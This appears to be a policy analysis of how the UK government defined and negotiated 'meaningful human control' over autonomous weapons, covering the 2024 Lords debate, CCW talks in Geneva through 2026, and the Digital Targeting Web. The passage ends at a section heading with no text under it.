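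Because of the word "or", a person who influences a weapon's behaviour counts as involved, even if that person can neither direct nor limit it. An engineer who selects training data qualifies, and so does an official who investigates a fatal strike afterwards. Yusef had warned about this when she distinguished human decisions from oversight. Every weapon involves human decisions at some stage, so this kind of involvement cannot distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones unless the ministry also says which decisions a person must make, and when.

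The ministry presented the list as a set of layers and did not suggest that any one would be enough. It also accepted the committee's recommendation on training, which called for operators to have the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary". That role is more definite than any in the ministry's own definition of involvement. But the ministry did not say when overriding would be necessary, and an operator cannot override a weapon that has no communication link.

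### How the government accepted "meaningful human control"

The committee had asked for a commitment to meaningful human control, and the government replied that it had already "clearly set out its commitment to ensuring meaningful human control (and therefore human accountability)". In the paragraph about adversaries, it wrote that this control is "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement" and "must always be considered" across the lifecycle.

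In 2022 the ministry had committed to "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". It now applied "meaningful" to "control" instead, which produced the phrase that Article 36 had been asking it to adopt for nearly 11 years.

Whether this concedes anything depends on how human involvement relates to meaningful human control. Involvement could be the means and control the end. Officials would then first ask what people must know and be able to do to control a weapon, and choose the kind of involvement that met those requirements. A critic could call the involvement inappropriate if it had not produced meaningful control. Enemark's proposal works this way, and the word "through" is consistent with this reading.

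But this interpretation requires a description of meaningful human control that does not depend on the human involvement, and the ministry did not supply one. It wrote a paragraph on each of its own terms but none on the phrase it was accepting. It did not adopt Enemark's five signs, Article 36's requirements or any substitute for them. Without such a description, control counts as meaningful whenever the ministry judges the human involvement appropriate, and nobody can show that a human role appropriate to the context fell short of meaningful control.

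The government therefore accepted the term but kept for itself the judgement of what it required. Article 36 could still point to a specific requirement that a weapon fails, such as a fresh decision for each attack, while a critic using the government's version would have to persuade the ministry that it had misjudged the context. The second sentence is also a weak commitment, because the ministry undertook only that meaningful human control would always "be considered".

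The government's position has some merit. The committee itself had described a minimum level of control as difficult to set, and Moyes had left his own thresholds open. It would be unreasonable to expect a single limit in minutes or square kilometres for every weapon. But the ministry could have answered Minor's questions to the same inquiry about whether such limits should exist, since they did not prescribe a size.

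The acceptance still had some value. It publicly committed the government to a phrase that parliamentarians could quote back at it, and it tied that phrase to human accountability, which the government agreed could never pass to a machine. These political constraints depend for their force on someone in Parliament asking what the words mean.

### The Lords debate of April 2024

The Lords debated the report on Friday 19 April 2024. Lisvane listed six points he welcomed in the government's reply, beginning with its commitment to meaningful human control (Hansard, 2024). He did not ask how the government had defined that term. "Two cheers so far," he said, then criticised the government for refusing a definition and an international instrument.

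Browne, a former defence secretary, spent his speech on the missing definition. He said that regulating weapons one could not define was like making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret and whose existence was a rumour. He accepted that the questions were complex, but thought that for a government "complexity should not be a refuge but a rebuke". He also noted that the government was understood to use NATO's definition of "autonomous", which left the word "parameters" undefined. The omission mattered because ministers had been relying on parameters to explain human control since 2013.

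Lord Holmes of Richmond wanted legislation on AI in general and autonomous weapons in particular. Lord Mitchell, a member of the committee, called the government's reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". Clement-Jones said the lack of a definition allowed ministers to assert that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons.

Several peers were more worried about too much restraint. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister, had feared that his committee would be "somewhat Luddite" and was relieved that it was not. He thought Phalanx was probably protecting sailors in the Red Sea at that moment, and was certain that states would not tighten humanitarian law. Houghton said some witnesses seemed to earn their living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into "an ethical challenge of Gordian complexity". He came away convinced that the armed forces of "more civilised societies"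 already regulated lethal force remarkably well, and he urged the government not to let undue caution inhibit progress. But he thought preserving human agency was perhaps the committee's most important finding.

Lord Stevens of Birmingham wanted the navy to "continue to proceed with speed". He argued that AI was a range of general-purpose technologies and that regulating it as a separate kind of weapon would be a category mistake. The Earl of Erroll worried that other countries would pay lip service to humanitarian law and use it to "shackle" Britain. Yet the example he gave was Britain's decision to join the convention banning cluster munitions, which he agreed with even though one of Britain's allies and other serious military powers had not joined.

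Earl Attlee gave an example for each side of the debate. He first imagined a drone finding an enemy armoured unit parked in the open, with its soldiers sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read the intelligence would realise that the unit had given up and should not be attacked, but an AI might detect only tanks. His second example was Ukraine, where each army jams the other's drones. He said a country fighting for survival would have to let its drones choose their own targets once it had lost contact with them, or else lose the war or suffer heavy casualties. Clement-Jones thought Attlee had in a sense argued against himself.

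Jamming makes some kinds of human control impossible, including approval of each target by radio and a late order to stop, but a commander can still limit the area, duration and types of target before launch. Attlee's second case is therefore a strong objection to requiring continuous supervision but a much weaker one to requiring tight limits. His first case shows why those limits matter, since the longer a drone flies out of contact, the more likely the enemy is to have surrendered in the meantime.

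The Earl of Minto, replying for the government, rejected a definition because humanitarian law already governed the weapons, and because states that flouted the law could use a definition against those that obeyed it. He said a swift agreement on an international instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries". He described human involvement throughout a system's lifecycle as the key safeguard, and said its form would vary with the system and its environment.

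Minto also gave the House a "categorical" reassurance that the ministry would always have "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control, responsibility and accountability". The word "therefore" resolves most of the ambiguity in the written reply. Minto was treating meaningful human control as a consequence of appropriate involvement, so involvement could not be appropriate and still fall short of meaningful control. No peer challenged the inference, and Minto was the last speaker before Lisvane wound up the debate.

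Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent had spoken for the Labour opposition. She wanted human decision-making to remain "at the core of every military action", and thought the lack of an agreed definition must make conversations with allies and industry harder. She asked whether the government would consider an agreed framework if it would not adopt a definition, and what new processes would ensure human accountability if some weapons became fully autonomous, "as seems increasingly likely". Minto replied that Britain had no such weapons and no intention of developing them. Labour won the general election that July.

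## The wording fight in Geneva, 2018 to 2026

In Geneva, British diplomats made much the same case as ministers made in Parliament, but they had to agree on wording with other governments. In 2024 Britain told the UN that its own standard must produce "meaningful human control". In 2026 it supported a draft that moved the word "human" away from "control".

### British wording up to 2023

Britain published working papers at the Group of Governmental Experts in 2018 and 2020. The United Kingdom's 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* cites both as describing a "lifecycle approach to human involvement and control". British officials therefore seem to have been taking this approach, which involves humans throughout a weapon's life, before the Ministry of Defence made it policy in June 2022. A ministry official had said in 2017 that Britain wanted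 the Group to establish a definition of meaningful human control, but the *Input* does not cite either paper for one.

By 2023 Britain was discouraging the Group from defining the weapons at all. In its statement *Characterization of LAWS*, it preferred "characterisation" because definitions could have "unintended consequences" and draw arbitrary lines unrelated to compliance with the law. It wanted states to identify the features that would make a weapon impossible to use lawfully, and to work out the conditions for using the rest. Human control appeared in the statement only as one of several elements the chair had mentioned.

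The British delegation also denied that autonomous weapons needed new law, saying in *Application of International Humanitarian Law (IHL)* that there was "no gap" in the existing rules. Another speaker had cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. Britain replied that states had banned those lasers, like chemical and biological weapons, for their effects, whereas AI was neither a type of weapon nor a type of effect. This is a reasonable objection to banning AI in weapons, but not to Article 36's proposal, which concerns how people use those weapons.

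### The allies' draft articles and the American phrase

Instead of a new treaty, Britain proposed "Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems" jointly with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The British delegation said in 2023 that this approach, which applied existing law to the features of these weapons, would give states a shared understanding of which "levels or uses of autonomy" were acceptable in which circumstances. Critics in Britain wanted the ministry to specify this too, as its policy set out no acceptable levels of autonomy for weapons.

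The American formula is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the British one, it has an adjective that lets the requirement vary. A person can be involved without judging anything, but Britain has narrowed this difference by explaining involvement as qualified people "exercising judgement to influence, direct or limit" a weapon. The American phrase also specifies judgement over the use of force, while Britain's extends to people who test or buy the weapon.

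Britain may have chosen its words to stay close to Washington, but this is an inference from the joint proposal and from the support the two delegations gave each other in meetings. None of the British papers and statements discussed here gives agreement with allies as a reason. There is also some evidence against the inference. An American delegate told the Group in September 2026 that the United States had "raised concern in the past" about the phrase "context appropriate", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Britain also has other allies, such as Norway, that wanted stronger language on human control.

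### "Must result in meaningful human control"

The 2024 submission contains Britain's strongest statement on the phrase. It says that context-appropriate human involvement "must result in meaningful human control" sufficient to satisfy British policies, ethical principles and obligations under humanitarian law.

In its reply to the Lords that February, the ministry had promised only that meaningful human control "must always be considered", and in April Lord Minto treated it as a consequence of appropriate involvement. "Must result in" is better wording than either because it makes control an outcome that the involvement might fail to produce. In principle, somebody could examine a weapon, find plenty of human involvement and still conclude that it was not enough.

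It is hard to decide what counts as enough. Two of the three standards, the policies and the ethical principles, are the government's own, and the main policy is context-appropriate human involvement itself. The third, humanitarian law, is independent, but British forces had to obey it anyway. The submission therefore adds no fixed requirement, such as a limit on area or a fresh decision for each attack, that a lawful weapon could fail. On the last page, officials also used a weaker verb, describing involvement as "supporting" meaningful human control.

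Other parts of the submission were clearer than earlier British texts. Officials defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability, and said that no state should develop or deploy them. The 2022 policy had only implied this circular definition.

They also answered a worry that the lifecycle approach would let commanders pass the blame to engineers. They wrote that developers must build a system its user can rely on, but that trained operators and commanders at every level remain accountable for its use. People who take part in decisions to use such systems "must understand" how to use them and what effect to expect. In 2022 the ministry had said only that understanding "may" include knowing where a system should not be used. The new sentence comes closer to Article 36's demand for information,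 though a trained user could know a weapon's expected effects in general without knowing much about a particular target area.

### The phrase in the rolling text

In 2023, states had given the Group the new task of agreeing on the elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could end up in a treaty or in something weaker. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected them in a rolling text that he revised as the talks went on.

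By 2025 its central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain also used the term "context-appropriate", although it is unclear whether Britain supplied it, and "judgement and control" was stronger than "involvement". Delegates still disagreed about what the phrase meant. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a background paper on it from the chair, and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a technical debate about it that September.

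In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure it by various measures. They should, for example:

- have a human assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously;
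- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that somebody can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

These are close to the limits Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 had asked the British government about in 2023. The draft had no numerical thresholds, but it specified what users should limit, which the June 2022 policy had not done. The limit on engagements mattered most for Article 36's concern with the individual attack, because it would have capped the number of strikes a single approval could cover.

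The draft was also weaker than Article 36's standard because it did not prohibit weapons merely for lacking human control. It did prohibit weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that one delegation at a January meeting with observers wanted the missing prohibition added. At the same meeting, the chair explained that he had moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suited governments that denied that human control was already a legal rule, but it was more awkward for anyone who, like Moyes, thought that existing law implied it.

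### Britain and the 42 states

On 5 September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states, which considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members joined the statement, but Britain did not.

Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* contrasted this silence with Britain's professed support for the CCW. In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement at the UN in New York that called the CCW the "best opportunity" for progress on these weapons. Article 36 said the statement's real purpose was to stop states from discussing the subject outside Geneva. It also quoted Keir Starmer, the prime minister, who had warned the General Assembly in 2024 that armies were using AI "without agreed rules" and promised that "the UK will lead again". The group thought British policy had no political direction beyond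 the "knee-jerk anxiety of its bureaucracy".

Article 36's reading of the New York statement is one interpretation, and a government can sincerely prefer a forum that includes Russia and the United States. Britain had said in its 2024 submission that the consensus rule was "crucial" because any rules would have to apply to every country likely to develop the weapons. But that preference doesn't explain why Britain didn't join Brazil's statement, which asked for negotiations in that same forum. Article 36 regretted that the draft did not ban weapons that target people, so it was not asking Britain to endorse its ideal treaty. It also thought Russia, the United States or others might well block negotiations anyway.

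Two months later, the United Kingdom's *General exchange of views* (2025), a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, praised a "significant step change" in the talks and called the rolling text the best opportunity for the Group to fulfil its mandate. But Britain wanted to use the text as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations", where the 42 states had said "negotiations". The same month, Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Britain wanted to encourage agreement on "appropriate norms and standards", according to Parallel Parliament.

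Support for negotiating on the text kept growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states in favour by 4 September 2026, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. Britain was among the ten delegations that spoke most often at the March 2026 session.

### "Control and human judgment"

When the Group met for its last session on 31 August 2026, the draft no longer said "context-appropriate". It said that "human judgment and control" were needed, added that this did not imply constant direct human control, and dealt with context in a separate paragraph.

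Stop Killer Robots welcomed the removal of a reference to an "appropriate" level. Its speaker said that people should always have the same "sufficient" level of judgment and control, though the measures for achieving it could vary. This was close to Britain's 2024 submission, which allowed human involvement to vary as long as it produced sufficient control. But they differed over what made control sufficient. The campaign considered the user's understanding of the weapon and limits on its operation to be key parts of meaningful human control, while Britain referred to its own policies and the law.

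On 1 September the chair proposed reversing the nouns to read "control and human judgment" because, he explained, a number of delegations found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. To balance the change, he offered a new sentence stating that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from an attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with humanitarian law. He also proposed deleting the reference to the number of engagements, since the draft already mentioned the scale of an operation.

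The United States welcomed the reversal. Its delegate said that "the group has never agreed on the terminology of human control" and that armed forces had built automated measures of control into weapons for decades. The United States holds that control and human judgment help people comply with the law but are not legal standards themselves.

Britain supported the change too. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate said the new order better reflected how states control their armed forces and weapons. Portugal had argued that morning that control must be inherently human. The British delegate understood the concern but replied that human mechanisms were "only one facet" of the controls that might be needed to comply with the law. "What is critical is that we maintain human judgment," she said. She also warned that focusing on one person's responsibility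 at a single point in a weapon's life could leave out other useful controls.

Her argument relied on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires people to weigh the expected effects of an attack against its anticipated military advantage. They then apply those judgments through "measures of control" on the weapon and on where and how it operates. She suggested that the paragraph explain this link, and Japan agreed.

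This was a more developed account than ministers had given Parliament. It has a human make the judgement, so it seems to reject the 2011 doctrine note's claim that a controlling system could assess proportionality by itself. It also resembles Moyes's explanation of "control", that a person who has made a legal judgement needs some means of acting on it. But Britain did not say how long a judgement made before launch remains valid, or which measures a commander must have, and it said that it was leaving the details of the measures aside.

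The British point about wording has some merit. A timer that makes a weapon destroy itself after an hour limits what the weapon can do even if nobody is watching, and it may work better than a tired supervisor. But Pakistan's delegate had a good answer. People choose the area, set the duration and the target profile, and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon, and "there is no other actor who would do these things". On this view, the self-destruct timer is an example of human control because a human set it. If the text applies "human" only to judgment, a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself.

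Israel's objection to the old word order shows that the change affected the text's meaning. Its delegate said that "human judgment and control", as a single concept, could suggest continuous control over a weapon in operation. Israel also wanted to remove the condition that a human determine that the attack would be lawful, because it thought the text should require a lawful outcome without prescribing how to reach it. Britain did not go that far, because its argument depended on people making the legal judgment.

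### The case for keeping "human control"

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked states the same day to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she listed the parts of the concept she wanted them to keep: a responsible chain of command, limits on operations (including the number of engagements), human authority over any change of target or mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon. She also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people but said it could wait for negotiations, so Human Rights Watch was defending a compromise. It urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form.

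Norway gave the fullest argument for the word "control". Its delegate said that "human control" keeps people central to the use of force as they delegate more tasks to machines, and underlines that people must interpret the law and apply it to the facts. It also means that they must be able to direct and limit the weapon according to their decisions. "Judgment" alone does not imply that ability, since a commander may judge an attack correctly and have no way to act when the facts change.

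Norway was "very skeptical" of the reversal and called the existing phrase, "human judgment and control", "already a major concession". It would consider the new word order if the rest of the text preserved the essence of human control. But it objected to the chair's new sentence, which seemed to make a decision before launch enough in every case. Article 57, the provision Britain had cited, also requires constant care to spare civilians, and Norway took this to mean that people must sometimes reassess an attack as circumstances change. Building on an Irish proposal, it wanted humans to "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgments while the weapon was operating.

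Singapore had already objected that a person could hardly intervene in air defences, which may have only seconds to react, and that the Irish wording seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway answered that it was not asking for constant control, but that if the law required a new judgment at some point, somebody had to be able to apply it to the weapon then. A gun that fires for a few seconds while a sailor watches might well meet this test, but a drone that searches a province for a week without a radio link would be much less likely to, at least if civilians moved into its path.

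The Red Cross took a middle position. Its delegate agreed that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon, but said that it does require humans to control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". The Red Cross therefore saw the measures in the draft as a minimum, which states could adapt in detail but not treat as optional. Canada, Israel and Turkey read them instead as examples to use where the context called for them. The Red Cross also wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements. Norway thought requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of engagements was a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent.

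### The adopted report and the Review Conference

The Group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and a United Nations (2026) transcript of the chair's later presentation. The reversed phrase had apparently survived. Hours before the adoption, another United Nations transcript shows, Turkey referred to the use of "control and human judgment" throughout the text and said that it created no new legal standard.

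Britain also joined the consensus on a working characterisation of the weapons, which seems at odds with what it had told the Lords. In 2024 the ministry had objected to definitions that could catch a weapon because of its "underlying system potential". Yet at this session British diplomats supported describing the weapons by what they "can" do, and the chair recorded before the adoption that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". He added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if its users choose only a class of targets and leave the weapon to pick the objects. That seems to cover Phalanx in automatic mode. The most likely explanation for the change is that no ban was attached to the characterisation, since the ministry had feared in 2024 that a definition would lead to one.

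Three weeks later the Washington Post reported that American and Russian representatives had removed safeguards from the draft. Its sources were documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). One of the safeguards was human review of targets selected by AI, according to IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026). Two governments cannot rewrite a consensus text without the others' acceptance, and Britain had openly supported the change to "human control". Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the Group's progress but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

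The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide on negotiations. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a treaty. The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday and ended in a compromise that gave countries two years to suggest regulations, which "could be legally binding, but could also be optional", according to NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes* (2026). Campaigners blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for the result, the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

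The compromise allowed for the norms and standards that Britain had preferred to a treaty. It also meant that even if the campaigners got the words "human control" restored in the next two years, the wording might not be legally binding.

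## What the wording allowed in 2026

The November conference produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons, so the main limits on British forces are still the general law of armed conflict and the ministry's 2022 policy. Campaigners had said from the start that "context-appropriate human involvement" could mean almost anything. In 2026 they got two concrete cases to argue about, when a minister talked about removing people from targeting decisions and journalists obtained slides about the armed forces' new targeting software.

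### What Al Carns said

Al Carns, the armed forces minister and a former marine, spoke to a newspaper in late May, after a drone industry summit in Riga. He was not speaking in Parliament or announcing a policy. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes him as saying that there must always be a human in the loop (usually a person who approves each strike), but that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". His reason was that Britain's adversaries "won't care" about having one.

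The Financial Times understood Carns to mean exceptional circumstances, and he insisted that his views were consistent with current policy. He said Britain had strict rules on autonomous weapons and "we'll stick to them". He added that some British missiles could already find and hit targets largely by themselves.

Carns was probably right about the policy. The 2022 policy never required a person to choose or approve each target, because it counts setting a weapon's parameters as involvement. A commander who fixes an area, a time limit and a type of target, then releases a drone that will lose radio contact, has taken the human out of the loop and may still have complied. The newspaper also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. If that is accurate, they wanted a much bigger change than the one Carns described, and one the policy forbids, since it says there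 "must be" context-appropriate involvement in such weapons.

The British phrase excludes very little, because somebody launches almost every weapon. Experts consulted by the Financial Times said that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, warned that removing them could still put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

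Whether Carns's proposal would breach meaningful human control depends on details he did not give. Article 36 requires a positive human decision to start each attack, made with enough information about the target area and the weapon. A missile that reaches a known column of vehicles minutes after it is fired might meet this standard even if it selects which vehicle to hit, but a drone that patrols for hours and moves from one attack to the next would not.

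Carns's reason matters as much as his examples because the British standard, unlike Article 36's minimum, can fall when an enemy behaves badly. The ministry said in 2024 that the type and timing of human involvement would depend partly on "likely threats", so an enemy's use of autonomous weapons could count as a reason for a smaller human role on the British side.

### Jamming, and what it does to limits

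The argument about jamming that Earl Attlee made to the Lords in 2024 would have been a better reason for Carns to give than the enemy's indifference. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly pick their own targets when Russia jams them. According to the Financial Times, one Ukrainian model, the Saker Scout, uses computer vision to find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment.

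The usual answer to Attlee's argument is that a commander whose drones will lose contact can still set limits before launch. An accident on 7 May suggests a weakness in this answer. Two Ukrainian drones heading for a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory discussed in the Latvian military was that jamming had disrupted the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves.

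If that theory is correct, the drones' target profile worked, since they found an oil facility, but the geographical limit failed. Such a limit depends on the weapon locating itself accurately, and an enemy who jams the radio link may well disrupt navigation too. This is a problem for both standards, since Article 36 also relies on limits of area and duration. It is worse for the British standard, which allows parameters to be the only form of human control during an attack and does not specify how robust they must be.

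Cole and Wilkinson (2026) mention a graver case in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with "no human involvement". Somebody presumably launched the drone and told it where to go or what to look for. That would probably count as involvement under the ministry's broad 2024 definition, even though "no human involvement" seems a fair description in ordinary speech. The ministry could therefore call the involvement inappropriate, but could not easily deny it.

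### The review that began in February

The Financial Times connected Carns's remarks with a review the government had launched in February, but the review's terms give little support for the connection. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), published on 20 February, asked companies and others for evidence by 13 March. It covers safety and operational regulations at each stage of bringing these systems into service, from development and testing to deployment, but excludes procurement. It does not mention the 2022 policy or human involvement in attacks.

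The ministry wanted rules "as permissive and simple as possible". It asked respondents where regulation had imposed unreasonable costs or delays, what obstructed testing, and what it should change, but not whether any rule was too weak. It also invited examples of any other "process, policy or regulation" that added time or cost, so a manufacturer could have complained about weapons reviews or the ethical principles. The invitation was not evidence that the ministry planned to act on such complaints.

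The minister Luke Pollard described the purpose in similar terms on 8 July, in reply to James Cartlidge, the shadow defence secretary, who had defended the British standard as a minister in 2023. Pollard said the ministry wanted to "ease the burden on industry and drive innovation", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*. He also mentioned a bill that would create regulatory "sandboxes", in which a regulator lets developers try out a product under relaxed or special rules before it has full clearance.

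A review of safety rules breaches neither standard, but it could affect both, because each depends on people knowing how a weapon behaves. In 2016 Moyes made predictable and reliable technology one of his key elements of meaningful human control, and the ministry counts testing among the layers of human involvement. Sandboxes could help if they let engineers find faults in realistic conditions, but would do harm if the ministry accepted a short trial in place of the evidence that full clearance would have required.

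The call for evidence defines autonomous systems as those that can "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making", although two years earlier the ministry had refused to define autonomous weapons, partly for fear of a ban. The new definition also covers unarmed machines and has no legal effect on weapons. But the ministry evidently found a broad working definition useful once its aim was to remove rules.

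### What the Digital Targeting Web does

The Digital Targeting Web is a set of connected systems that the ministry is building to help its forces find and strike targets faster. The government announced it in May 2025. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, says it links "sensors" such as radars and drones, "deciders" who analyse what the sensors find and choose a response, and "effectors", which are mostly weapons. The web is meant to work across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, so that a ship's radar could supply a target to an army gun.

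POST calls the web a decision support system for human operators and gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a warship detects drones heading for a British island base and shoots down some of them. Its data goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a nearby RAF jet to deal with the rest. In the other, a ground radar detects a suspected tank. The web shows a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby.

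People clearly order the attack in the island example. The tank example stops at the choice of weapon, before anyone has authorised a strike. The dispute over human control is about that authorisation, though a reader would naturally assume that the commander gives it next.

British soldiers used the web in an exercise in May 2026, according to Rozouvan's *UK DIP 2026*. *The Defence Investment Plan*, published by the Ministry of Defence on 30 June, gives the web £1.8 billion over four years and says it will let Britain "strike faster and with greater effect than its adversaries". The government has promised a basic version in 2026 and plans to reach full capability between 2030 and 2035.

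Speed is the main attraction, and it puts pressure on the people making the decisions. If sensors and software produce ten times as many possible targets, staff have a tenth of the time for each, unless the ministry hires more people or lets the software do more of the checking. According to a 2025 Alan Turing Institute report cited by POST, military AI could increase the number of objects that forces find and strike while reducing the time and resources each one needs.

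### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit news organisation, reported on 13 November 2026 on ministry slides it had obtained about the web. The approach was reportedly described as "autonomous by default, human by exception". This suggests that people step in only when something unusual happens, which fits awkwardly with a system that is supposed to support human decisions.

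How serious that is depends on which decisions the phrase covers. Software can pass radar data to a headquarters by default, or send a drone to take a closer look, without undermining either standard. Matching a target to a weapon raises more concern, because the law requires attackers to take care to protect civilians when choosing weapons. A commander who sees only the software's first choice may not learn that a smaller warhead was available. A person could still control such an attack if the system showed the alternatives and left time to consider them.

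Identification is a harder case because Article 36 wants the operator to know why a specific object has become a target. If software identifies objects as enemy tanks and a person reviews only the doubtful cases, the operator accepts most identifications without checking them. The attack might fail Article 36's information requirement even if somebody later presses a button. The British standard would probably allow it if the ministry judged that trained staff, testing and occasional checks were enough for the circumstances.

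The difference is clearest if "autonomous by default" covers the decision to strike. The web would then attack unless a person objected. Article 36's 2013 paper ruled this out by requiring a positive human action to start an attack. The British policy does not rule it out, because it does not specify whether a supervisor must approve a strike or only be able to stop it. A ministry lawyer could argue that a person who handles exceptions is supervising. The government would find it harder to reconcile this with its 2024 statement to the UN that involvement "must result in meaningful human control", but it decides for itself when that result has been achieved.

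Somebody also has to decide what counts as an exception. If the software flags only low-confidence cases, people will never see its high-confidence errors, which may be the most dangerous. If people must spot the exceptions themselves, they face the problem Laura Nolan described to the Lords in 2023, that humans are very poor at monitoring machines that are usually right.

The policy has another gap because its commitment concerns "weapons which identify, select and attack targets", and a targeting web that sends its results to the pilot of an ordinary jet is arguably not a weapon. Daragh Murray had warned the Lords about such software. The ministry's ethical principles would still apply, including the requirement for "clearly defined means" of human control, but they cover all military AI and set no minimum level of human control for a strike.

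The change of vocabulary in 2024 has obscured all this. POST, for example, tells parliamentarians in its online briefing that Britain "operates a 'meaningful human control' policy" for AI-enabled systems. That is a fair report of what ministers say, but a member who knew the phrase from Article 36 could easily conclude that a person must positively decide on each attack.

### How critics responded

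In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) responded to the Bureau's report on the day it appeared. He raised concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. The last concern is the least obvious and may be the most useful. The ministry's lifecycle approach counts investigations after an attack as part of human involvement, and accountability is one of Article 36's three requirements. If nobody records whom a strike has killed, investigators have little evidence and engineers cannot learn which of the software's identifications were wrong.

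Three weeks earlier, Overton (2026) had objected in *Britain's military AI revolution* to the wider programme's secrecy and weak safeguards, and to the ministry's reliance on private contractors. Secrecy matters particularly under the British standard. Outsiders can check a fixed rule against a known fact, such as whether a person ordered the strike, but to check whether human involvement was "appropriate" they also need to know the context in which the ministry judged it.

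Drone Wars UK had criticised the British policy before the slides came out, when the army awarded 26 companies contracts for AI to support targeting decisions. The group's *Killing By Code* called the policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and said that nobody could know how it would operate in practice. Calling it meaningless is a little too strong, since the policy would forbid the optional human involvement that some officials reportedly wanted. But the group has a good point about practice, because an officer could not tell from the policy alone whether a system that is "autonomous by default" would comply.

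The group's director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability" and would inevitably mean more civilian casualties. He is probably right about oversight and accountability if the number of people making the decisions stays the same. Civilian casualties would not inevitably rise, because software might make fewer mistakes per strike than tired staff do, but it would have to be much more accurate to offset a large increase in strikes.

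American targeting in Iran gives Cole's worry some support. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. They did in days what had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Cole and Wilkinson write that an AI algorithm reportedly identified a school as a target, that the data was allegedly out of date, and that human oversight did not catch the error. If these reports are right, people were in the loop but lacked the information that meaningful control requires. This is a reason for the ministry, and for campaigners who ask only for a human in the loop, not to treat human approval as sufficient.

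Defence analysts were less hostile to the technology. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, advised European armed forces to balance speed with legal and ethical safeguards. RUSI's study of the British programme, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, came out ten days before the Bureau's report and concluded that the web had strong foundations. Its main recommendations deal with authority, funding, skills, common standards and realistic tests. One is for the ministry to balance assurance with operational pace, but none specifies what a person must decide before a strike.

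Cole and Wilkinson wanted mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. They argued that rapid investment without these safeguards could undermine the security it was meant to provide. Their proposals would make either standard easier to enforce but do not determine which one Britain should adopt.

### The ethics panel stops meeting

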